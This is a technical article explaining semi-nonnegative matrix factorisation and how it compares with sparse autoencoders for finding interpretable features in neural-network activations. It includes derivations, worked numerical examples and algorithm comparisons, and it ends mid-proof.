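# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

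## Activations, latent features and sparse autoencoders

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) approximates a matrix as the product of two others, the second of which has no negative numbers. Since 2025, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have used it as a baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one to try to split those states into parts that a human can recognise. Semi-NMF also splits these states into parts, but without an encoder network. If it does nearly as well, then a simpler method can achieve much of what people credit to SAEs.

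### The activation matrix

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vision transformer splits an image into patches. Each layer then produces a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for every token or patch. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers often record activations from the residual stream, where every component of the network adds its output to a running sum for each token. They also record activations inside the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons.

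To study a layer, a researcher runs the network on a large body of text or images and records the activation vector at the same place each time. These vectors form the columns of the activation matrix A, which has d rows and n columns. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, so their A would have 512 rows and 8 billion columns.

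Each row of A records one neuron's activations across the inputs. The obvious way to interpret the network is to look for what the inputs with the largest values in a row have in common, but often they seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

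### Features as directions

The usual response is to look for meaning in directions, that is, in fixed patterns across all d entries of the activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat an activation a as a weighted sum of such directions:

$$a \approx y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 + \dots + y_k z_k$$

Each z is a direction that stands for one property of the input, such as the text being in French, and the matching y measures how strongly that property is present. The direction is called a latent feature because it has to be inferred and can't be observed directly. In the best-known example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this hypothesis, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from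 a weak one, in which they suit only some concepts. They survey the field and find considerable support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

The feature directions may fail to line up with the neurons only because of the choice of axes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two features and two neurons, with one feature on each neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation fully recovers both features.

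Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a more troublesome explanation. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and reading one of them also picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were almost always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

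An example from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity helps. Three unit directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features. Rare features seldom coincide in this way. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension d, so large spaces have room for far more of them than a plane.

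Researchers still disagree about whether superposition is the reason neurons in large language models are polysemantic. A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that training can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and must handle four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

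In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing that most supposedly polysemantic neurons have one main function that earlier researchers had missed. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages from Cammarata's essay in which he reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. He also estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B (each neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is unconvinced. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

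Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features with or without superposition, so a comparison of semi-NMF with SAEs does not depend heavily on settling this dispute. The dispute does affect how many features to look for, because if superposition holds, a full list has to be overcomplete, with k larger than d.

### Dictionary learning

Nobody hands the researcher the directions or the weights, so a method has to find both from A alone. Write the k directions as the columns of a matrix Z, the dictionary, and the k weights for each activation as a column of a matrix Y, the codes. Dictionary learning is then the problem

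$$\min_{Z,\,Y} \; \|A - ZY\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to constraints on } Z \text{ and } Y,$$

where the Frobenius norm, squared, adds up the squares of all the entries of the error. The constraints carry most of the weight. Without them one could take k = d, set Z to the identity matrix and Y to A, and get a perfect fit that explains nothing. Several familiar methods differ mainly in what they forbid:

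| Method | Dictionary Z | Codes Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | perpendicular unit columns | any sign |
| k-means clustering | free (the cluster centres) | a single 1 per column, zeros elsewhere |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | nonnegative | nonnegative |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | nonnegative |
| Sparse coding | columns of limited length | few nonzero entries per column |
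| SAE | usually unit columns | few nonzero entries, computed by an encoder |

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a work on explaining large vision models, covers PCA, k-means, NMF and SAEs within this framework. It notes that the codes depend linearly on the activations in PCA but nonlinearly in k-means and NMF, and suggests that this nonlinearity may be essential for extracting good concepts.

With an overcomplete dictionary, finding the codes is hard even when the dictionary Z is fixed. Each activation gives d equations for k unknown weights, with k larger than d, so in general infinitely many codes fit exactly. Requiring the fewest nonzero entries narrows the choice, but finding such a code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Classical algorithms therefore relax the problem or search greedily. They do this separately for every activation,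 then update the dictionary and repeat.

### Matrix factorisation before sparse autoencoders

NMF became widely known through a 1999 paper by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung. They factorised photographs of faces with both Z and Y nonnegative, and the columns of Z looked like parts of faces. This happens because features can only add to the picture. If one feature contains too much, no other feature can subtract the excess, so the method tends to learn parts.

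Vision researchers later applied the same idea to activations instead of pixels. Deep Feature Factorization (Collins et al., 2018) ran NMF on a convolutional network's feature maps for several images at once, and drew each feature as a heat map that marked matching regions across the images. Invertible Concept-based Explanations, or ICE (2021), also rebuilt the activations from the codes and passed them through the rest of the network to check how much of the prediction was preserved. CRAFT (Fel et al., 2023) factorised activations of image crops, and used earlier layers to split concepts that seemed to be mixtures. Because NMF finds its codes by optimisation and not by a simple formula, CRAFT needed implicit differentiation to compute the gradients that trace a concept back to pixels.

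This worked because the layers in question ended in a ReLU, so A had no negative entries. The residual stream of a transformer can contain negative values, and the MLP layers of many language models use activation functions whose outputs can fall below zero. Plain NMF cannot represent such data, since a product of two nonnegative matrices is itself nonnegative. Its best possible approximation of the activation (2, −3) is (2, 0), which leaves 9 of the 13 units of squared length unexplained. Shifting or otherwise preprocessing the data can make every entry positive, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure that the researcher wants to study. Semi-NMF, which Chris Ding and colleagues published in 2010, drops the sign constraint on Z and keeps it on Y. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), which brought the method to MLP activations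 in language models, chose it because those activations can be negative.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had earlier applied a closely related method to BERT, a 12-layer language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned a single dictionary for the outputs of all its layers. The codes had to be nonnegative and sparse, the dictionary entries could take any sign, and k was typically larger than d. They used no encoder and instead computed each activation's code with an iterative solver called FISTA.

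One of their features responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. Its code did not separate that sense from the others in the input layer, but nearly did by layer 4. A classifier using only this one number identified whether "left" was a verb, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned for tagging parts of speech. The result is striking because the feature was learned without labels, but the feature was picked as an illustration, so it is little evidence about the typical column of the dictionary.

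### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE replaces the search for each code with a formula. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W, after subtracting a bias vector b, adds a second bias c and applies a ReLU. The decoder is linear:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{a} = Zy + b$$

The columns of Z are again the features and y is again the code. Training adjusts W, Z and the biases by gradient descent to make the following loss small on average:

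$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|y\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the code entries, so a larger λ gives sparser codes but a worse fit. Penalising the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but that number has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimise it. With the absolute-value penalty, the SAE can reduce the penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking every code entry and lengthening the columns of Z to compensate. Barez and colleagues explain that implementations typically hold the columns at length one to prevent this.

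Even then, the penalty pulls every active entry towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with the TopK rule. The encoder computes W(a − b), keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. (K is the number of active entries per activation; k is still the size of the dictionary.) The researcher can then choose the sparsity directly instead of tuning λ. In their tests on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, TopK also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and the difference grew with scale.

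They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Training large SAEs can leave many features "dead", meaning that they stop activating on any input. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90% of the features in some of their runs. They reduced the share to 7% in the largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The reconstructions were still lossy. When the SAE's output replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

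Dictionary learning does not require an encoder, and Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing an SAE. They give two reasons for the choice. An SAE scales easily to billions of activations, whereas a method that solves a new optimisation problem for each one does not. They also feared that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder, with one matrix and one ReLU, has roughly the power of the network's own layers. By this second argument, a factorisation that reconstructs activations better than an SAE may still have found features that the network does not use.

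Neither reason implies that an SAE finds better features. The comparative studies that Barez and colleagues survey suggest that its main advantage over classical dictionary learning is that it is faster once trained, though its codes may be less sparse. In a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A ReLU SAE also has nonnegative codes and a dictionary whose entries can take either sign, as in semi-NMF. This raises the question of how much a trained SAE adds to a simple factorisation of the same matrix.

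## How semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation decomposes activations

Semi-NMF trains no encoder. Its features and its codes both come from minimising one quantity, the squared reconstruction error. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, a manuscript that appeared in a journal in 2010, look for the Z and Y that solve

$$\min_{Z,\,Y} \; \|A - ZY\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } Y \ge 0,$$

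where Y ≥ 0 means that no entry of Y is negative, while Z is unconstrained. The squared norm adds up the errors of the separate columns, so once Z is fixed the problem splits into n small ones. For each activation, one looks for the nonnegative weights that bring a combination of the features as close to it as possible.

### The cone of possible reconstructions

For a layer with two neurons, a dictionary might contain two features, (2, −1) and (0, 3). The activation (4, 1) equals twice (2, −1) plus once (0, 3), so its code is (2, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. Reconstructing the activation (1, −2) exactly would require half of (2, −1) minus half of (0, 3), but codes can't contain negative coefficients. The best nonnegative code is (0.8, 0), which gives the reconstruction (1.6, −0.8) and a squared error of 1.8.

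The weighted sums of a set of features form a cone if the weights can be any nonnegative numbers. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) contrasts this cone with the convex hull, for which the weights must also add up to one. In the plane, the cone of two features is the wedge between their directions, extending from the origin without limit. Fitting semi-NMF means turning the edges of the wedge until it lies as close as possible to all the activations. Only the directions of the features matter, since doubling a feature and halving its codes leaves ZY unchanged.

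The wedge also explains why some codes are zero. An activation strictly inside it, such as (4, 1), needs both features, while an activation on an edge needs only one. If an activation is outside the wedge, the closest point of the wedge is on an edge or at the origin, so at least one code is zero. The objective itself does not reward zeros. With more features than dimensions, the cone can cover the whole space, in which case the constraint rules out no activations.

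Nonnegative codes are easier to read than signed ones. A code of zero means that the feature is absent and a larger code means more of it, so sorting one row of Y lists the tokens or image patches where that feature is strongest. In PCA, a negative code needs a separate interpretation, because the inputs at the negative end of a direction may share a property that has little to do with what the inputs at the positive end share. Large positive and negative codes can also cancel, so many strong components can add up to an activation with a small norm.

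Semi-NMF does not completely remove cancellation, because the features it adds together can have opposite signs on the same neuron. In the small example's activation (4, 1), the second neuron's value of 1 is the sum of −2 from one feature and +3 from the other. Guo and Zhang (2017) object in *Sparse Deep Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that this offsetting makes it hard to see the features as parts of a whole. Ordinary NMF avoids it by making the features nonnegative too.

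### From K-means to semi-NMF

Ding and colleagues came to the method from clustering. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest of k centres and minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} y_{ij}\,\|a_j - z_i\|_2^2,$$

where y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if activation j belongs to cluster i and 0 otherwise. Each column of Y then holds a single 1, so multiplying Z by Y just copies out the right centre for each activation, and the sum equals ‖A − ZY‖². K-means therefore minimises the same error as semi-NMF under a much stricter rule for the codes.

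Relaxing the rule reduces the error in approximating the activation (4, 1). If (2, −1) and (0, 3) are cluster centres, the nearer one is (2, −1), and the squared error is 8. If that centre can have any nonnegative weight, the best weight is 1.4, and the error falls to 7.2. If the activation can use both features, the error is zero.

*A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) points out that semi-NMF becomes K-means if the rows of Y are perpendicular as well as nonnegative. The inner product of two nonnegative rows is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero, which means that no activation uses two features. The remaining weights may still differ in size, so strictly speaking each cluster is a ray from the origin, and K-means also requires the weights within a cluster to be equal. The paper describes semi-NMF without perpendicular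 rows as soft clustering, in which each code measures how well an activation fits a cluster.

Semi-NMF features are not necessarily typical members of their clusters. Ding and colleagues factorised a matrix of seven columns in five dimensions with k = 2. For every column, the larger of the two semi-NMF codes corresponded to the cluster that K-means had assigned. But the distance between the features and the cluster centres was 0.53 after all the vectors were scaled to length one. A feature only has to mark an edge of a cone that contains the data, and there may be no data near that edge.

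To produce features that resemble the data, the same paper introduces convex-NMF, which requires every column of Z to be a weighted average of actual activations. In the seven-column example, convex-NMF brought the features to within 0.08 of the centres, but its error was slightly higher, at 0.309 against 0.279 for semi-NMF. The singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the best factorisation without any sign constraint, improved on semi-NMF's error only in the fifth decimal place. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) presents the two methods as successive steps, in which semi-NMF removes the requirement that the centres be nonnegative and convex-NMF then restricts them to weighted averages of the data.

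The table takes semi-NMF as the reference point and lists what one has to change to get each of its relatives.

| Method | Change from semi-NMF | Where a reconstruction can lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-NMF | none | in the cone of the features |
| PCA | codes of any sign, perpendicular features | in a flat subspace |
| K-means | exactly one code per activation, equal to 1 | at one of k points |
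| NMF | features also nonnegative | in a cone with no negative coordinates |
| Convex-NMF | features are weighted averages of activations | in a cone inside the cone of the data |

Convex-NMF takes a lot of computation on large collections of activations because its algorithm uses the inner products between all pairs of data points, and a million activations have a trillion of these. Shifting the data until every entry is nonnegative takes little computation, but it seems to make the results worse. When Ding and colleagues did this to a standard test set of waveforms, the share of points that semi-NMF put in the right cluster fell from 59% to 50%, about the same as K-means achieved on the original data.

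### Solving for the features

Gillis and Kumar (2014) proved in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the best Z and Y together is NP-hard, even with a single feature. Finding one matrix is much easier when the other is fixed, so the standard algorithm improves Z with Y fixed, then Y with Z fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling.

The step for Z is ordinary least squares, because Z has no constraint. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives a formula for the best Z:

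$$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top \big( Y Y^\top + \lambda I \big)^{-1}$$

In the original algorithm λ is zero. The matrix YYᵀ has only k rows and k columns, so inverting it takes little computation unless the dictionary is very large. But it has no inverse if one feature has a code of zero for every activation, or if two features always occur in the same proportion. Ding and colleagues use a pseudoinverse in these cases. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* instead sets λ to a small positive number, known as a ridge term. This is equivalent to adding λ times the squared size of Z to the objective, which slightly favours short features and keeps nearly redundant ones from growing very long with opposite signs.

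### Updating the codes

The step for Y is harder because of the constraint. Plain least squares would produce negative codes, and setting these to zero afterwards does not in general give the best nonnegative ones. Ding and colleagues instead multiply each code by a positive factor, so that a positive code can never turn negative:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

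The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division and square root are also applied entry by entry. The subscripts mark the positive and negative parts of a matrix, both written with nonnegative numbers. For example, an entry of −3 has a positive part of 0 and a negative part of 3.

ZᵀA holds the inner product of each feature with each activation, and ZᵀZ holds the inner products of the features with one another. The numerator contains the terms that raise a code, which are large when the feature points the same way as the activation or when other active features point against the feature and need offsetting. The denominator contains the terms that lower the code, which are large when the feature points away from the activation or when active features, including the feature itself, already cover that direction. The denominator minus the numerator is half the slope of the error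 with respect to the code, so the code grows when raising it would reduce the error, shrinks when lowering it would, and stays the same when the numerator and denominator are equal.

### One update by hand

Keep the two features (2, −1) and (0, 3) fixed, and let A have three columns: (2, −1), (0, 3) and (4, 1). The exact codes are easy to see. The first two activations are the features themselves, and the third is twice one plus the other:

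$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 4 \\ -1 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y_{\text{exact}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Start with every code equal to 1. Each activation then has the same reconstruction, (2, 2), and the squared errors are 9, 5 and 5, which add up to 19. The update needs two products:

$$Z^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & 7 \\ -3 & 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \\ -3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

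Consider the code of the feature (0, 3) in the activation (2, −1), which ought to be zero. The inner product of the two is −3, so it adds nothing to the numerator and 3 to the denominator. The two features have an inner product of −3 with each other, which adds 3 times the other feature's code, or 3, to the numerator. The feature's inner product with itself adds 9 to the denominator. The ratio is 3/12, its square root is 0.5, and the code drops from 1 to 0.5. The other five work in the same way:

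| Activation | Feature | Numerator | Denominator | New code | Exact code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 8 | 5 | 1.26 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (0, 3) | 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (2, −1) | 3 | 8 | 0.61 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 12 | 9 | 1.15 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 10 | 5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | (0, 3) | 6 | 9 | 0.82 | 1 |

The squared errors are now 1.81, 1.52 and 1.37, so the total has fallen from 19 to about 4.7. The code in the last row started at its exact value, 1, but fell to 0.82. Because the other code of that activation was still too small, a value below 1 gave a better fit.

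Solving for Z with these codes changes the features to roughly (2.86, −1.82) and (−1.27, 3.70) and lowers the error again, to about 2.7. The original features could have fitted the data exactly, but they were not the best match for codes that were still wrong. The new features span a wider wedge that still contains all three activations, so they also allow an exact fit. Because many dictionaries can fit the same data equally well, the algorithm may never return to the original features.

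### Why the error cannot rise

With λ = 0, the least-squares step finds the best Z for the current codes, so it can't increase the error. For the codes, Ding and colleagues use a substitute function that equals the error at the current codes and is at least as large everywhere else. Moving to the minimum of this function can't increase the error either, because the error there is at most the function's minimum, which is at most its value at the current codes, where it equals the error.

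The substitute also has to be easy to minimise. In the true error the codes of one activation are tangled together, because features overlap. Two standard inequalities separate them. One replaces the terms that push codes down with squares, and the other uses the fact that x is never less than 1 + ln x to replace the terms that push codes up with logarithms. Apart from constants, what remains for a single code y with current value y′ is

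$$\frac{p}{y'}\,y^2 - 2\,q\,y' \ln y,$$

where q is the numerator of the update and p the denominator. This function has its minimum at y = y′√(q/p), which is the update rule, and is where the square root comes from. For the code that fell to 0.5 in the example, the function is 12y² − 6 ln y, and its minimum is indeed at 0.5. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as y approaches zero, so the function rises without limit there and the minimum is always at a positive number.

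The error never rises, but it may not reach its lowest possible value. Ding and colleagues write that the algorithm converges to a local minimum. Gillis and Kumar dispute this because the error can keep falling but level off at a point where a small change to the codes would reduce it further. The proof in the original paper shows that at any limit, each code entry multiplied by the slope of the error with respect to that entry is zero. This condition holds whenever an entry is zero, even if increasing that entry would reduce the error.

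### Codes that shrink without vanishing

Codes can get stuck at zero, because zero times any factor is still zero. Gillis and Kumar call this locking. In the example, if the code of (2, −1) in the activation (4, 1) had started at zero, no update could have raised it, and with the features fixed, the squared error of that activation would never have fallen below 16.

The opposite problem is more common. A code that starts positive and should be zero gets closer to zero without reaching it. In the activation (2, −1), repeated updates take the code of the absent feature from 1 to 0.5, 0.36 and 0.28. It is still 0.10 after ten updates and about 0.009 after a hundred. Progress slows because the fit is nearly exact by then, so the numerator and denominator are almost equal and each update multiplies the code by a factor close to 1.

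Codes fall faster when the activation lies outside the cone. For (1, −2), the unwanted code eventually shrinks to about 63% of its previous value at each update, and reaches 0.007 after ten updates. In single-precision arithmetic, it would round to exactly zero only after more than 200 updates.

In practice, most semi-NMF codes are nonzero. Ding and colleagues ran semi-NMF on seven datasets, mostly text, and found that between 82% and 99.9% of the codes were nonzero, even when they counted a code as zero if it was less than a thousandth of the average for its feature. For convex-NMF, the range was 49% to 64%. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of exactly 256 nonzero codes per image patch for semi-NMF, the same as for PCA with 256 components. Such a round average suggests that no code was zero.

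The algorithm is only partly responsible for the nonzero codes, because an activation strictly inside the cone of a small dictionary needs every feature anyway. But we learn little about semi-NMF from a simple count of nonzero codes, because a leftover of 0.0001 from the algorithm counts as much as a code of 5.

### Algorithms that reach zero

Two other ways to update the codes can set them to exactly zero and raise them again later. Coordinate descent, which Gillis and Kumar recommend, takes one feature at a time. With everything else fixed, the best codes for that feature have a simple formula:

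$$y_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{z_i^\top r}{\|z_i\|_2^2}\right)$$

Here r is the activation minus the contributions of all the other features. For the activation (1, −2), with both codes again starting at 1, the code of (2, −1) becomes 1.4. The formula then gives a negative number for (0, 3), so its code becomes exactly zero. On the next pass the code of (2, −1) settles at 0.8, which gives the best possible fit. Gillis and Kumar report that coordinate descent takes almost the same amount of computation per round as the multiplicative rule and converges much faster.

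Projected gradient descent changes all the codes at once. It takes a step against the slope of the error and sets any negative results to zero:

$$Y \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; Y - \tfrac{1}{L}\,Z^\top (ZY - A)\Big)$$

The number L is the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, which makes the step short enough not to increase the error. Guo and Zhang use a version with Nesterov acceleration, which starts each step from a point extrapolated from the previous two solutions. With Z fixed, the gap between the current error and the lowest possible error then shrinks as 1/t² after t steps, instead of 1/t. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* found that projected gradient performed about as well as multiplicative updates in early trials. It uses the multiplicative rule because it is simpler, but suggests projected gradient for future work because it is easier to combine with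 penalties.

The projected gradient step also shows how close semi-NMF is to an SAE. If the codes start at zero, one step gives max(0, ZᵀA)/L, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, just like an SAE encoder that uses the transpose of the dictionary. In the worked example, L is about 10.6 and this single step gives

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.47 & 0 & 0.66 \\ 0 & 0.85 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}.$$

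The zeros are already in the right places, but the other codes are too small. Further steps correct their sizes by accounting for the overlap between features. Fel and colleagues make the same connection for NMF, semi-NMF and K-means, and suggest viewing these methods' repeated steps as an encoder with many nonlinear layers. So although semi-NMF has no trained encoder, its encoding procedure can be more powerful than an SAE's single layer.

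### Fitting in batches

Fel and colleagues also note that classical methods such as NMF usually need the whole activation matrix at once, which makes SAEs more attractive for large collections. Semi-NMF can partly avoid this requirement because its formula for Z uses the activations only through the products AYᵀ and YYᵀ, each of which is a sum with one term per activation. One can therefore process the activations in batches, add each batch's contribution to two running totals, and discard the batch.

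To fit their semi-NMF baseline, Beattie and colleagues find the codes for each batch with multiplicative updates, splitting ZᵀZ into its positive and negative parts once and reusing them. They then solve for the dictionary from two accumulated totals, with a ridge term. For a vision model with 1,024-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 256 features, the two totals hold about 330,000 numbers, whereas a matrix of the 100 million patches they trained each SAE on would hold about 100 billion.

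The method loses some accuracy because the totals mix codes from different stages of the fit. Early batches contribute codes that suited an early dictionary, and the method does not recompute them after the dictionary changes.

### Where to start

The algorithm finds different solutions from different starting points, and some starts are useless. If every code in Y were equal and the algorithm solved for Z first, the ridge formula would make all the features identical. They would then receive identical updates and stay identical. Random starting values prevent this. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* draws the initial codes uniformly between 0 and 1 and the initial entries of Z from a normal distribution.

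Ding and colleagues instead use K-means to initialise the codes. They set each entry to 1 if the activation belongs to that cluster and to 0 otherwise, then add 0.2 to every entry because the multiplicative update rule cannot change entries that are zero. Gillis and Kumar use coordinate descent, which can change zero entries, but they found that adding 0.2 still led to faster convergence and better solutions.

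A third option starts from the SVD, which gives the best fit without any sign constraint, and converts its codes into nonnegative ones. Gillis and Kumar tested two such conversions against random and K-means starts on thousands of artificial matrices with 100 rows, 200 columns and k set to 20 or 80. The simpler conversion has a guaranteed error bound, but it usually gave a higher error than random starts after 100 rounds. The more elaborate one reached the lowest possible error whenever the data lay well to one side of some plane through the origin, and it generally needed only about ten rounds. On such data with k = 80, errors after 100 rounds averaged 5.5% above those of the best unconstrained fit for random starts and 1.9% above for K-means starts. On pure noise with k = 20, however, random and K-means starts gave slightly lower errors than either conversion.

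None of these artificial tests used an overcomplete dictionary, so they are weak evidence about the dictionaries that researchers compare with large SAEs. In language models, with dictionaries of at most a few hundred features, the choice of initialisation has affected speed more than feature quality.

### Sparse codes and sparse features

Papers on semi-NMF use "sparse" for two properties. Codes are sparse if each activation uses few features. L0 measures this kind of sparsity, and SAEs are trained to achieve it. Features are sparse if each one involves few neurons. Since codes are columns of Y and features are columns of Z, one can impose either property without the other.

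The usual way to get sparse codes is to add an L1 penalty to the objective, as in a ReLU SAE. The codes are never negative, so the penalty is μ times their sum, where μ sets its strength. Its slope is constant, so it pushes small codes towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas a squared penalty pushes less as the codes shrink.

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, work out the effect of an L1 penalty when the dictionary's features are perpendicular unit vectors. The penalty shrinks each inner product between a feature and the activation toward zero by a fixed amount, and sets the code to zero if the inner product is smaller than that amount in absolute value. They call this soft thresholding. If the inner products are 3 and 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the codes are 2 and 0. Hard thresholding keeps the largest entries unchanged and sets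 the rest to zero, which here gives 3 and 0. With nonnegative codes, soft thresholding is a ReLU with a negative bias, and hard thresholding corresponds to the TopK rule in SAEs.

In the multiplicative rule, the penalty adds μ/2 to the denominator. This makes unwanted codes decay faster but never makes them exactly zero. With μ = 2 in the worked example, the code of the absent feature in the activation (2, −1) eventually loses about 23% at each update, whereas without the penalty its decay keeps slowing. The penalty also makes the code of the feature that is present settle at 0.8 instead of 1. Projected gradient produces exact zeros because the penalty lowers every code by a fixed amount before the method sets negative ones to zero. FISTA, the solver that Yun and colleagues used for their BERT dictionary, is an accelerated method of this kind. As in an SAE, the penalty works only if the features'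 length is limited.

Guo and Zhang compare penalties on the codes and on the features in multilayer NMF models. Penalising the codes makes the model describe each sample with as few features as possible, while penalising the features makes each one capture a local piece of the input, such as part of a face. They note that forcing the features to be sparse tends to spread the codes more evenly, so making one matrix sparser may make the other less sparse.

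*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* makes only the features sparse. After each training step, it applies a winner-take-all rule to every column of Z, keeping the entries with the largest absolute values and setting the others to zero. If the rule kept one neuron per feature, (2, −1) would become (2, 0). The paper keeps the top 1% of entries for Llama 3.1 8B (about 143 of 14,336 neurons) and Gemma 2 2B, and the top 5% for the much narrower GPT-2 Small (about 154 of 3,072). It also scales each feature's codes to length one and rescales the feature so that ZY stays the same.

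Winner-take-all removes the guarantee that the error never rises, since deleting most of a feature's entries can undo part of the least-squares fit. But it also reduces each feature to a short list of neurons, which is useful inside an MLP block, where each coordinate is a neuron. Such a list would mean less in the residual stream, where the coordinate axes have no such special role. The rule doesn't limit how many features an activation uses, so a dictionary from this paper can have very sparse features and still give almost every token a nonzero code for every feature.

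## What the nonnegativity constraint does and does not determine

Requiring nonnegative codes costs little accuracy. Gillis and Kumar compare semi-NMF with the truncated SVD, the best fit without a sign constraint. They prove that semi-NMF with k features can do at least as well as the SVD with k − 1. If A<sub>k</sub> is the SVD's approximation with k features and E<sub>k</sub> is the lowest error that semi-NMF can reach or approach with k features, then

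$$\|A - A_k\|_F \;\le\; E_k \;\le\; \|A - A_{k-1}\|_F.$$

The lower bound holds because a semi-NMF is also an unconstrained factorisation, so its error can't be lower than that of the best unconstrained factorisation. The paper's abstract calls the semi-NMF error "smaller" than the upper bound, but the theorem allows equality. For instance, the error and the upper bound are both zero if k − 1 features fit the data exactly.

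### One extra feature

To prove the upper bound, start from any factorisation with k − 1 features b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>k−1</sub> and codes of any sign. For each activation, find the most negative code and let s be its absolute value, or zero if no code is negative. Adding s to every code of that activation makes them all nonnegative, but it also shifts the reconstruction by s times the sum of the features. A new feature, z<sub>k</sub> = −(b<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>k−1</sub>), cancels the shift if its code is s:

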